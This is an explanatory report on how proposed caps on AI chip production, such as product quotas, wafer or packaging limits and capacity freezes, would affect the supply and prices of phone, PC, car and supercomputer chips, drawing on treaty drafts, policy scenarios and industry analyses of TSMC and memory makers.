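# How a cap on AI chip production would affect consumer, industrial and scientific computing

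## What would be capped, and what do AI chips share with other chips?

A cap on AI chip production is a legal limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make. The idea comes from people who want to slow or halt frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Training such a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. These chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because they come from a handful of factories and a government can count them. As of December 2026, governments restrict who may buy AI chips, mainly through US export controls, but none limits how many its factories make.

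AI chips share much of their manufacturing with other chips. The company that makes nearly all of the best AI chips also makes the processors in most new phones, and the firms that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for nearly every computer. Whether a cap would affect those other products depends first on which manufacturing step it limits.

### How manufacturers build an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of AI (multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers) and sold for data centres. The usual example is Nvidia's H100. It cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt to AI development. According to the essay, such chips are tens to thousands of times better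 than ordinary computer processors at AI work.

The word "chip" is a little misleading, because an AI chip contains several pieces of silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two processor dies (pieces cut from a larger disc) and eight stacks of memory on a slab of silicon. Separate industries make the processors, make the memory and join them together, and each has its own bottlenecks.

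The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants AI development halted. Google, AMD and, in China, Huawei design others. All of them use specialised software to design their circuits. Deloitte notes that the United States tightened and then eased its export restrictions on this software in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has no processor factory of its own, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms.

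The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany as the main suppliers. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit on to it, and other machines etch material away or lay new material down. This cycle repeats layer by layer, dozens of times over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for the optics.

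Engineers call each generation of this technology a process node. Node names such as "5-nanometre" no longer measure any part of the circuit. The newest nodes are called leading-edge and the old ones mature. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. As of 2025, most AI chips came from versions of its 5-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants could run. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories. China's SMIC makes AI chips without EUV machines, but PauseAI reports that a large share of the chips it prints are defective.

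Factories measure their capacity in wafers a month, and AI chips use up wafers quickly. A Blackwell accelerator has two processor dies, each a little over 800 square millimetres, which is about the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A wafer has room for roughly sixty of these dies, enough for thirty accelerators if none were faulty. The same wafer would hold several hundred phone processors.

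The memory comes from other factories. Nearly all computers, phones and servers use DRAM as their working memory, and AI accelerators use a special form of it called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. To make HBM, manufacturers thin finished DRAM dies, stack eight or more of them and run vertical wires through the stack. The stack sits right beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron. Micron makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware.

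Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base called a substrate. TSMC makes Blackwell dies at a factory in Arizona, but all its CoWoS lines are in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, the Arizona dies travel some 7,000 miles across the Pacific for packaging and are then assembled into servers before any return to American data centres. Most of the substrates come from Japan and Taiwan.

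### Which steps other chips go through

The table gives the typical case for each kind of chip. There are exceptions in every row.

| Chip | Wafers for the processor | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Leading-edge or close to it, mostly TSMC | HBM | Advanced |
| Phone processor | Leading-edge, mostly TSMC | Low-power DRAM | Simpler, often with the memory on top of the processor |
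| PC processor | Leading-edge or close to it, TSMC or Intel | Ordinary DRAM | Mostly simpler; some models join several dies |
| Gaming graphics card | Close to leading-edge, often the same node family as AI accelerators | Graphics DRAM | Simpler |
| Car controller | Mostly mature nodes | Usually built into the chip | Simpler |
| Supercomputer chip | Leading-edge or close to it | HBM, ordinary DRAM or both | Advanced for accelerators |

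Phones and PCs meet AI chips at the wafer and again at the DRAM factory, but hardly at all in HBM or CoWoS. Gaming cards are closer relatives. Nvidia designs both kinds, and its gaming processors contain smaller versions of the same matrix-arithmetic circuits. The car controllers in the table are the small chips that run things like brakes, windows and engine timing, and they have the least in common with an H100. (The chips behind a car's screens and driver assistance are more like phone processors.)

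Supercomputers are hard to separate from AI hardware because many of them run on AI accelerators or closely related chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions physics and weather simulation as other uses for AI chips, but attributes the great majority of demand to AI. The MIRI draft lists "every supercomputer" among the machines that would be monitored.

A cap on AI chips also needs a definition of an AI chip. The text drafted at MIRI covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and may also cover hardware that users could effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues argue that current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplying circuits; a phone processor, for example, has no HBM. But they concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that designs will change. They leave the exact definition to an annex that has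 not yet been written. For monitoring, they avoid this problem by adding up the computing power of a whole cluster, whatever chips it contains. That works less well for a production quota, because an inspector at the factory has to decide whether a given chip counts against it.

The draft has a second, much wider category, "advanced computer chips", which covers all chips made at the 28-nanometre node or better. It includes phone and PC processors, gaming chips and some of the chips in cars. Countries that signed could trade the non-AI chips in this category freely among themselves, but sales to countries outside the agreement would need authorisation.

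### Three places to put the limit

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of measures governments could use to stop risky AI work, lists a few for chip factories. Inspectors could check that a factory makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. Governments could also control EUV machines and silicon wafers, watch for new factories, and shut down existing ones. Outsiders could confirm the shutdowns from satellite images and electricity use. Apart from shutdowns, these measures suggest three kinds of cap.

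A product cap limits finished AI accelerators and leaves the factory free to use its remaining wafers for anything else. Regulators could count units, but a designer could then stay within the limit while making each unit faster, so a cap on total performance is harder to get around. The common unit of performance is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which the MIRI draft sets at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related score, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Under a cap on total performance, a chip with twice the score would use twice as much of the quota.

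An input cap limits wafers, HBM or packaging, regardless of which chips they go into. Its advantage is that inspectors can count wafers or CoWoS units without having to define an AI chip. The choice of input determines which chips the cap affects. A cap on CoWoS would bind almost only AI and supercomputer chips, while a cap on leading-edge wafers would also count every phone processor.

A capacity freeze forbids new factories or production lines but leaves existing output alone. Governments could enforce it by watching construction sites and refusing to let ASML ship more machines. Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while the equipment that made it can keep making chips for many more, so someone might care more about factories than about chips.

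### Who proposes limits, and how far they go

The best-known recent plan includes almost no limit on production. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, from about 2030 until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would put auditors in the factories. Alexander adds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspection, and that buyers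 would need permission to resell. The rules would not cover consumer chips unless their output grew far beyond today's.

Plan A's rules govern where AI chips go, but they do not cap chip production. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that world computing power in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. The scenario's reporting thresholds imply a world total of about 280 million when the agreement starts, so Plan A allows roughly two hundredfold growth in about five years.

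The MIRI draft is stricter. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the making of its HBM and processor, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant where this tracking was not possible would have to stop production until it was. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, contains the same rule. It describes a halt to all new chips as the worst case, but an unlikely one because there are so few factories to watch.

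The draft also provides for a cap on production. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could limit the total number of AI chips made each year. This is meant to prevent what the draft calls breakout, in which a country builds up a large stock of chips, leaves the agreement and races ahead before others can respond. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Both governments would have to agree to it, and the draft suggests no figure. The draft also comes close to freezing manufacturing capacity. Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally be allowed, but each sale of the equipment to make them would need the Council's unanimous consent. Research into better ways of fabricating AI-relevant chips would be restricted as well.

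*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes quotas more central to its plan. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a package of controls, including limits built into the hardware and a registry of chips. Under its production controls, governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, using measures such as memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. Countries or blocs would then divide a global quota among their manufacturers, and a company would need a licence to produce above a set level. Factories would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with shipments. The paper doesn't give a number for the ceiling either. It separately proposes a register of critical equipment, including the machines for HBM and CoWoS-style packaging. The register would track the machines without limiting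 them, but it would give regulators most of what they needed to run an input cap.

One of their models is the American system of annual production quotas for controlled drugs. Alexander uses the regulation of the same drugs to argue that Plan A's rules would be tolerable, but he lists "occasional crippling shortages" among its drawbacks. Plan A includes registration and inspection but no general quota on AI chips, so his warning about shortages applies more to the Pause Button than to the plan he was defending.

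In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested "Plan A*", which would keep much of Plan A but heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue at the slower pace that would result. The participant guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The proposal is only a sketch and includes no rules for factories.

Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips if tracking production and stopping smuggling proved impossible. They prefer not to, because a ban would sacrifice the benefits of running existing AI on new hardware. Even with a ban, inspectors would have to check that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes stopping production of new AI chips as simple, with factories continuing to make other chips, such as phone chips,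 under supervision.

*AI 2040* includes a shutdown option, "Plan S", which would stop frontier development worldwide and indefinitely. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for this option but expects that such a deal would eventually break down. In Hamamoto's summary, existing data centres would keep running under Plan S, and the agreement would cover all of the world's advanced chip-making capacity. The factories would be controlled but not demolished, although people sometimes speak of Plan S as if it meant tearing down the chip industry.

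Some people advocate dismantling chip production. The AI researcher David Krueger wants governments to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", meaning both the advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips. Krueger expects phones and laptops to remain, and thinks consumers would give up little except AI. But the factories he has in mind are chiefly TSMC's, and he does not specify in his outline whether TSMC would close entirely or only stop making certain products. Another commenter on *AI 2040* proposed shutting down both the EUV machines and the older generation of lithography machines, to return chip technology to roughly its 2005 level. The commenter acknowledged that this would affect all computers.

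## Would a cap make other chips scarcer or more plentiful?

A cap could do either, depending on what it limits. A product cap reduces factories' AI orders but leaves the factories running, so other buyers face less competition for wafers and memory. A cap on wafers shrinks the total supply, and phone makers then have to bid against AI companies for what remains. A capacity freeze doesn't reduce supply at first, but if AI companies keep buying more, other buyers will get less.

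### How each cap affects prices

The supply of leading-edge wafers hardly responds to price in the short run. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that TSMC must build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines, before it can install new production lines. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. During that time, each wafer that goes to an AI company leaves one fewer for other buyers.

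Under a product cap, AI chip designers have no use for wafers beyond their quota, however much their customers would pay for more chips. They stop bidding for the surplus wafers, and the price of those wafers falls until other buyers want them. AI accelerators become more expensive because the same customers are competing for fewer of them, but the extra money goes to whoever holds the quota and doesn't push up the price of wafers.

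A quota that counts units may free few wafers, because designers can put more silicon into each unit. Halving the number of accelerators frees no wafers if each one uses twice as much silicon. Memory per accelerator is already growing fast. According to Chiam and colleagues, it rises by half between Nvidia's Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and then roughly fourfold with Rubin Ultra. A fixed cap on total performance avoids this problem, and it frees more wafers each year as designers get more performance out of the same silicon.

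A cap on wafers cuts supply without reducing demand, so the price rises until enough buyers drop out. Those who earn least from each wafer drop out first, and in 2026 they are mostly not AI companies. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. Some customers have reportedly offered double the normal price for wafers, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), a think-tank study of whether selling older Nvidia chips to China takes supply from American buyers.

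Other input caps work more like a product cap. A limit on CoWoS packaging would restrict accelerator production and free wafers for phone chips. As the Institute for Progress notes, the scarcest input limits how many accelerators a company can finish, so spare wafers don't help without the capacity to package them. The limit would also have to cover alternatives, since Amkor and ASE already do some of this packaging and Intel has a competing method.

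A limit on HBM would also hold back accelerators, but designers could partly avoid it by using other memory. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to put low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, into some of its AI chips by the end of 2026. Nvidia is doing this to reduce power consumption, but it puts the company in competition with Apple, Samsung and every other Android manufacturer for that memory. A tight limit on HBM would give other chip designers a reason to make the same switch.

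A capacity freeze doesn't make other chips scarcer while demand stays flat. Once AI demand grows, AI chips compete with other chips for the same capacity, as in the memory market Fortune describes, where manufacturers divide a fixed supply of wafers between ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### An illustrative example

Suppose one process node makes 160,000 wafers a month, 96,000 for AI chips and 64,000 for all other chips. These numbers are illustrative but fairly close to estimates for TSMC's 3-nanometre node in late 2026.

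| Case | Wafers for AI | Wafers for other buyers | Change for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 96,000 | 64,000 | – |
| Product cap halves AI output | 48,000 | up to 112,000 | up to +75% |
| Total cut by 48,000, AI outbids others | 96,000 | 16,000 | −75% |
| Total cut by 48,000, shared in proportion | 67,200 | 44,800 | −30% |
| Freeze, AI's share rises to 86% | 137,600 | 22,400 | −65% |

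The same 48,000 wafers can be a large gain or a large loss for phone and PC makers. A wafer cap may also do little to slow AI if AI companies outbid other buyers and keep all 96,000 of their wafers. To halve AI output in that case, regulators would have to cut the whole node to 48,000 wafers, leaving none for other buyers. Sharing the cut in proportion would be less severe for other buyers, but halving AI output would then also halve phone and PC output.

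The 86 per cent in the last row is the share of 3-nanometre wafers that Chiam and colleagues project for AI in 2027. It is not a forecast of what a freeze would do, because they expect TSMC to add capacity and attribute part of the change to phone makers moving to a newer node. How much of the loss is due to a freeze depends on what would have happened without one. Suppose the node would otherwise have grown to 200,000 wafers a month. If AI companies wanted only 137,600 of them, other buyers would have had 62,400, so the freeze would reduce their supply by 40,000. If AI companies would have taken 86 per cent of the larger total, other buyers would have had only 28,000, so the freeze would reduce their supply by 5,600.

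The gain under a product cap is uncertain too, because other buyers may not want 75 per cent more wafers. If each 1 per cent cut in price raised their orders by about 1 per cent, the price would have to fall by 43 per cent for them to buy all the extra wafers. If they responded half as strongly, it would have to fall by two thirds. Their response would probably be weak at first, because the processor is only one of many costs in a phone, and Chiam and colleagues describe the phone and PC markets as saturated.

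Phone makers also can't use extra processors if they are short of memory. A product cap would help because each accelerator left unbuilt frees memory wafers as well as processor wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM uses about three times as much wafer as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026), a critique of US trade policy, puts HBM's share of memory makers' wafers at 20 per cent by the end of 2026, up from 2 per cent in 2023. If a cap halved the 2026 share, the wafers left for all other memory would increase by an eighth.

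### How quickly could factories switch?

The machines that make AI chips can mostly be used to make other advanced chips. According to the Institute for Progress, all versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre node run on the same core equipment, and engineers switch between them by changing settings such as temperature and pressure. TSMC has said that its advanced nodes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and it regularly converts some 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre. A line that loses its AI orders could therefore make phone or PC processors. It would do little to help a car maker short of brake controllers, because those chips are designed for much older nodes. Some of the equipment that turns DRAM into HBM would stand idle, because ordinary memory doesn't need it.

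Moving factory capacity from one company to another takes longer than moving it between one company's products. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from its older H200 chip to Rubin, and within weeks it was restarting the H200. But Nvidia had already booked that capacity. A phone-chip company taking over those wafers would need a contract and a finished design for the right node, and would then have to wait several months for the factory to make the chips.

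Nvidia would also have to release the capacity it has booked. It has reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2026 and has manufacturing commitments at TSMC until at least 2027. After a sudden product cap, it could hand back its wafers, pay for them and leave them unused, or use them to make gaming cards, which some buyers unable to get AI chips would want. Governments could shorten this stage by including a requirement to release booked capacity in the cap, or by announcing the cap well before it took effect.

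Shoppers would notice even later. Jon Peddie Research's *AI demand pushes hardware prices higher* reports that a recent rise in TSMC's prices would reach the shops only in mid-to-late 2027, because products already on their way to market use wafers bought under old contracts. Card makers and retailers then add their own margins and sell their old stock first. A fall in wafer prices would have to go through the same steps.

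### Would chipmakers refill the lines?

The closest precedent for removing a large buyer is TSMC's loss of Huawei in 2020. On 15 May that year, the US Commerce Department barred manufacturers that use American equipment from supplying chips to the Chinese telecoms company. *Apple chip contract would help Taiwan Semiconductor fill a Huawei-shaped hole* (Barrett, 2020) put Huawei's share of TSMC's income at roughly 15 per cent. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that other customers were already hoping to fill any gap. Shipments to Huawei ended in mid-September, and PhoneArena's *TSMC benefits from heavy demand for 5nm chips* lists Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and AMD among the remaining customers for 5nm chips. TSMC reported fourth-quarter revenue of $12.68 billion, up 4.4 per cent from the previous quarter and 22 per cent from a year earlier. Its full-year profit growth was the strongest in a decade,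 according to Caixin's *TSMC Posts Strongest Growth in a Decade* (2021).

TSMC replaced Huawei, one of its biggest customers, almost at once. This is good evidence that other chip companies can take over freed capacity, but weaker evidence that they would get it cheaply. Demand for chips was booming in 2020, so TSMC had no need to offer discounts. People who could no longer buy a Huawei phone presumably bought another brand, which moved part of the demand to TSMC's other customers. Buyers who could not get accelerators under a cap would not buy phones instead. The cap would also leave more capacity to fill, since halving AI output in the example frees 30 per cent of the node.

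Memory makers behaved differently when demand for electronics fell in 2022. Kioxia and Micron began cutting production late that year and Samsung followed in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Continuous Production Cuts by Memory Manufacturers* (2023). Fan and Li's *The next golden decade for DRAM* reported that the three main DRAM makers would probably supply up to 25 per cent fewer wafers in 2023 than in 2022. Analysts expected Samsung's cuts at least to slow the fall in prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to Cut 3D NAND and DRAM Production*. But most of Samsung's rivals were cutting older lines while expanding newer ones, and the added output often exceeded the cuts. Memory prices were still falling in September 2023.

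A foundry that lost half its AI orders would face a similar choice. Most of the cost of a chip factory is in the building and machines, so an idle line costs nearly as much as a busy one, and selling wafers at a low price can be better than not selling them. But if a dominant supplier offers cheap wafers to new customers, its existing customers will soon ask for the same price. TSMC might prefer to keep its prices up and leave some lines empty. If it left half of the freed capacity in the example idle, other buyers would have up to 88,000 wafers instead of 112,000. They would still be better off than before the cap, unless TSMC raised prices to make up for its lost AI income. Competition from Samsung and Intel limits how far it could raise them, but both make far fewer advanced chips.

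### Would AI companies always win the bidding?

The worst result for phone makers under a wafer cap, 16,000 wafers, is based on the assumption that AI companies will pay whatever it takes. That has not quite happened in memory. The Internet Governance Project puts profit margins at 70 per cent or more on HBM and 20 to 30 per cent on ordinary DRAM, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep switching production to HBM. But in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, and possibly more so. Their account fits 2026 better, because memory prices had risen about fivefold in a year, which very likely pushed margins on ordinary DRAM above 30 per cent.

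A shortage therefore partly limits itself. As other chips become scarce, their prices rise until the factory earns as much from a phone maker as from Nvidia. Phone makers would probably end up with between 16,000 and 44,800 wafers, but they would pay AI prices for them, and their customers would pay more for phones. Long-term contracts could protect a company as large as Apple for a year or two. The cap would first affect smaller companies without such contracts.

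### MIRI's two claims

MIRI has made two reassuring statements about the effect of its proposals on other computing. They sound alike but concern different things.

Scher and colleagues write that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects" because AI chips are easy to recognise. The same sentence appears in treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is plausible, but it is about inspection, either under a scheme with no cap, such as Plan A, or alongside a product cap. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander similarly guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. Neither estimate covers how a government limit on output would affect prices.

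The wording of the inspection rules could also affect the supply of other chips. At a plant that inspectors cannot track, the MIRI draft would stop only AI chip production, while *How to Catch a GPU* refers to halting production at the plant. If that meant all production, a dispute over access to one TSMC factory could also stop it from making phone processors.

The other claim, about stopping production, comes from an essay on the book's website. According to the essay, preventing the fabrication of specialised AI chips "need not have much effect on consumer hardware". It argues that Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown enormously along with AI while other users of the same chips have shown no comparable growth, so nearly all the demand must come from AI and few other users would lose anything. The argument leaves out the wafers and memory that AI chips share with other chips. Under a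 product cap, this makes the claim too cautious, if anything, because a complete ban on AI chips would free all 96,000 AI wafers in the example. The claim doesn't hold under a wafer cap, or under a freeze while AI demand is growing.

The answer also depends on which consumer hardware counts as AI chips. In an online discussion of the treaty, someone who helped write it expected the most powerful desktop graphics cards marketed for AI to count. The same person thought banning top gaming cards would be tolerable but banning laptops would not.

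The draft treaty could restrict manufacturing capacity as well as AI chip output, because its Executive Council can block sales of the equipment that makes AI chips. The definition of that equipment includes lithography, deposition and etching machines, which also make phone chips. Another paragraph leaves trade in equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted between members, and the draft doesn't settle which rule applies to a machine that can make both. If the Council treated such machines as AI equipment and refused to approve sales, the result would be close to a capacity freeze. This would do little harm to buyers of other chips under a tight cap on AI chips, because AI could not take a larger share of capacity. But the draft permits a cap without requiring one. If there were no cap, phone makers would have to rely on the treaty's limits on AI training to hold down AI demand for chips.

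### The case against

A reader of David Krueger's proposal to dismantle chip production asked whether he wanted to shut TSMC entirely. The reader assumed not, but noted that Krueger also talks of closing mines, which would seem to rule out anything made from high-quality silicon. If TSMC stays open and only drops AI chips, other buyers can have up to 160,000 wafers in the example. If it closes, they get none from TSMC and must turn to Samsung, Intel or older factories that already have customers. Krueger defends his proposal by saying that phones and laptops have not improved much recently. Even if he is right about quality, someone still has to make enough of the older chips to meet demand.

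Enforcement could cause shortages under a well-designed product cap too. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence or its access to lithography machines. Such penalties are credible because they would hurt the company, but losing lithography machines would stop TSMC from making chips for Apple as well as Nvidia. Fines would be safer for buyers of other chips. They offer OPEC and the US farm programme of 1933 as models for the quotas. Both restricted the supply of a product, but they reveal little about how a quota affects other goods made in the same factory.

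If a product cap made consumer chips plentiful, regulators might start to worry about those instead. Plan A would consider tradable quotas or compulsory redesigns if consumer chip production were heading for about twice its present level. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and it would get there sooner if the cap freed a large number of wafers from AI.

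The most developed economic objection concerns export controls, but it also applies to a capacity freeze. The Internet Governance Project argues that American restrictions on China removed extra DRAM capacity that could have eased the memory shortage, and that phone and laptop buyers are paying more as a result. The argument is sound but incomplete. When demand jumps, an additional factory greatly helps the buyers who would otherwise be served last. But the restrictions were only part of the cause, since Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were free to build more and mostly moved existing wafer capacity to HBM instead.

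The objection does not apply to a product cap, which would reduce the AI demand behind the shortage. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames AI for the scarcity of ordinary memory in phones, laptops, consoles and cars. eeNews Europe expects that if AI companies bought less memory than manufacturers are preparing for, the resulting glut would hurt the manufacturers and be a relief to people who build PCs.

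## How do phone and PC processors compete with AI chips for factory capacity?

In 2026 the main AI accelerator families moved from TSMC's 5-nanometre node to its 3-nanometre lines, which until then had mainly made phone and PC processors. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 now use the same node as many of the best-known consumer chips. The consumer chips that Chiam and colleagues list on this node are Apple's A17 to A19 phone processors and M3 to M5 Mac processors, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, MediaTek's Dimensity phone chips, and Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors.

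Making an extra AI chip may not reduce the supply of phone processors, even if both are made on the same node. The factory might have spare wafers, or another AI company might take any that Nvidia gave up. The Institute for Progress's study of chip exports to China offers a way to check.

### The Institute for Progress study

In January 2026 the US government began allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The rule includes no method for checking this, so the Institute for Progress proposed one. Under its test, making chips for China takes capacity from American customers if those chips share an input with chips made for Americans, the input is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have got it.

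The study distinguishes two kinds of sharing. Under unit rivalry, two chips need the identical part, so a part used in one is unavailable to the other. For example, the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, both use the same eight-layer stacks of HBM. Under capacity rivalry, two chips need different parts made largely on the same machines, and the study sets the threshold at roughly 70 per cent shared equipment. Unit rivalry takes effect sooner because Nvidia can move memory stacks between its own products without anyone else's approval, whereas TSMC or a memory maker has to change its production plans before capacity rivalry has an effect.

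An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so each H200 uses the memory for 0.75 of a B200, and 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. American customers would therefore lose 3,375 trillion operations a second (0.75 × 4,500 trillion) for every 1,979 trillion that China gained, or 1.7 times as much.

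The figure of 75,000 is a maximum because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce more stacks. It also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. If only wafers were short, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, because a B200 has two large processor dies and an H200 has one of about the same size.

The Institute for Progress concluded that producing new H200s would almost certainly take capacity from American customers. It found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would do so, since few customers were still buying H100s or H200s. Combined sales of the two chips had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Only new production matters to phone makers, because they have no use for a finished H200.

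The study compares AI chips with one another, but the rule it interprets also protects phone and PC processors made on similar or newer nodes. In one of its two scenarios, Nvidia gains capacity at TSMC that other customers lose. If Apple were one of them, iPhone and Mac buyers would be worse off.

### The same test for phones and PCs

| Input | AI chips | Phone and PC chips | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
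| 3-nanometre wafers | Rubin, TPU v7, Trainium3 | Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek phone processors; Apple and Intel PC processors | Strong |
| 5-nanometre wafers | H200, B200 | AMD's Ryzen 9000 PC processors; some cheaper phone processors | Strong |
| 2-nanometre wafers | Part of AMD's MI400 | Some flagship phone processors | Growing |
| Advanced packaging | Nearly all accelerators | Few | Weak |
| Substrates | Large, with many layers | Smaller; phones mostly use another type | Moderate for PCs, weak for phones |

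Two chips made on the same version of a node are close to being unit rivals, because they need the same slots on the production line. Chips on neighbouring nodes are capacity rivals. TSMC's advanced nodes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, well above the study's threshold, so even making a Blackwell on the 5-nanometre node uses equipment that could help make an iPhone processor.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and they expect its share to reach 86 per cent in 2027. Their figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators. They estimate that phones use 437,000 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubins, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. If a wafer yields 500 working phone processors, the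 same quarter would make about 55 million of them, so each Rubin takes as much wafer capacity as nearly 80 phone processors. By the same arithmetic, a product cap that cut Rubin output by a million would free about 156,000 wafers, over a third of what phones use in a year.

Whether phone makers would get the wafers that an AI chip company gives up depends on who else wants them. If Nvidia alone gave up some 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, Google or Amazon would probably take it before Qualcomm could. Stopping H200 production for China would therefore do little for phone buyers, whereas a cap on all accelerators would do more.

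Under such a cap, some of the freed wafers might still go to data centres. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for general-purpose server processors, which use the same leading-edge nodes. AMD and Intel design both server and PC processors. If the cap didn't cover server processors, the companies could use freed wafers for server chips first, although fewer accelerators would also mean fewer servers to hold them.

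### How large is the shortage?

The highest estimate of the shortage comes from Wei, who said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was about three times what TSMC could supply, according to the Institute for Progress. TSMC has since expanded, but TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put its 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, still too little to fill its orders.

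On the July call, an analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the gap was really much larger. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap". He had already explained why customers' requests are a poor guide to demand. He believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Rival AI companies may each be planning to win the same business, and customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. The threefold figure therefore probably overstates how many wafers customers would buy.

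TSMC's 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity was still in short supply in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). On the October earnings call, Wei said that the gap remained large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to a Chinese news report, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

TSMC's accounts give some idea of how phones have fared. In the third quarter of 2026, phones brought in 21 per cent of its revenue and high-performance computing 68 per cent, according to the Chinese transcript of the October earnings call published by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. The 68 per cent includes PC processors as well as AI chips. Phone revenue rose 10 per cent from the previous quarter, while total revenue rose 16 per cent. Phones' share of revenue therefore fell, and higher prices may account for some of the growth in phone revenue.

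### Packaging and smaller parts

Few phone or PC processors need CoWoS. Apple's recent phone processors mostly use InFO, a different TSMC packaging method with no silicon interposer. A shortage of CoWoS can protect phone makers, as a cap on it would, because it limits AI chip production and so reduces competition for factory capacity.

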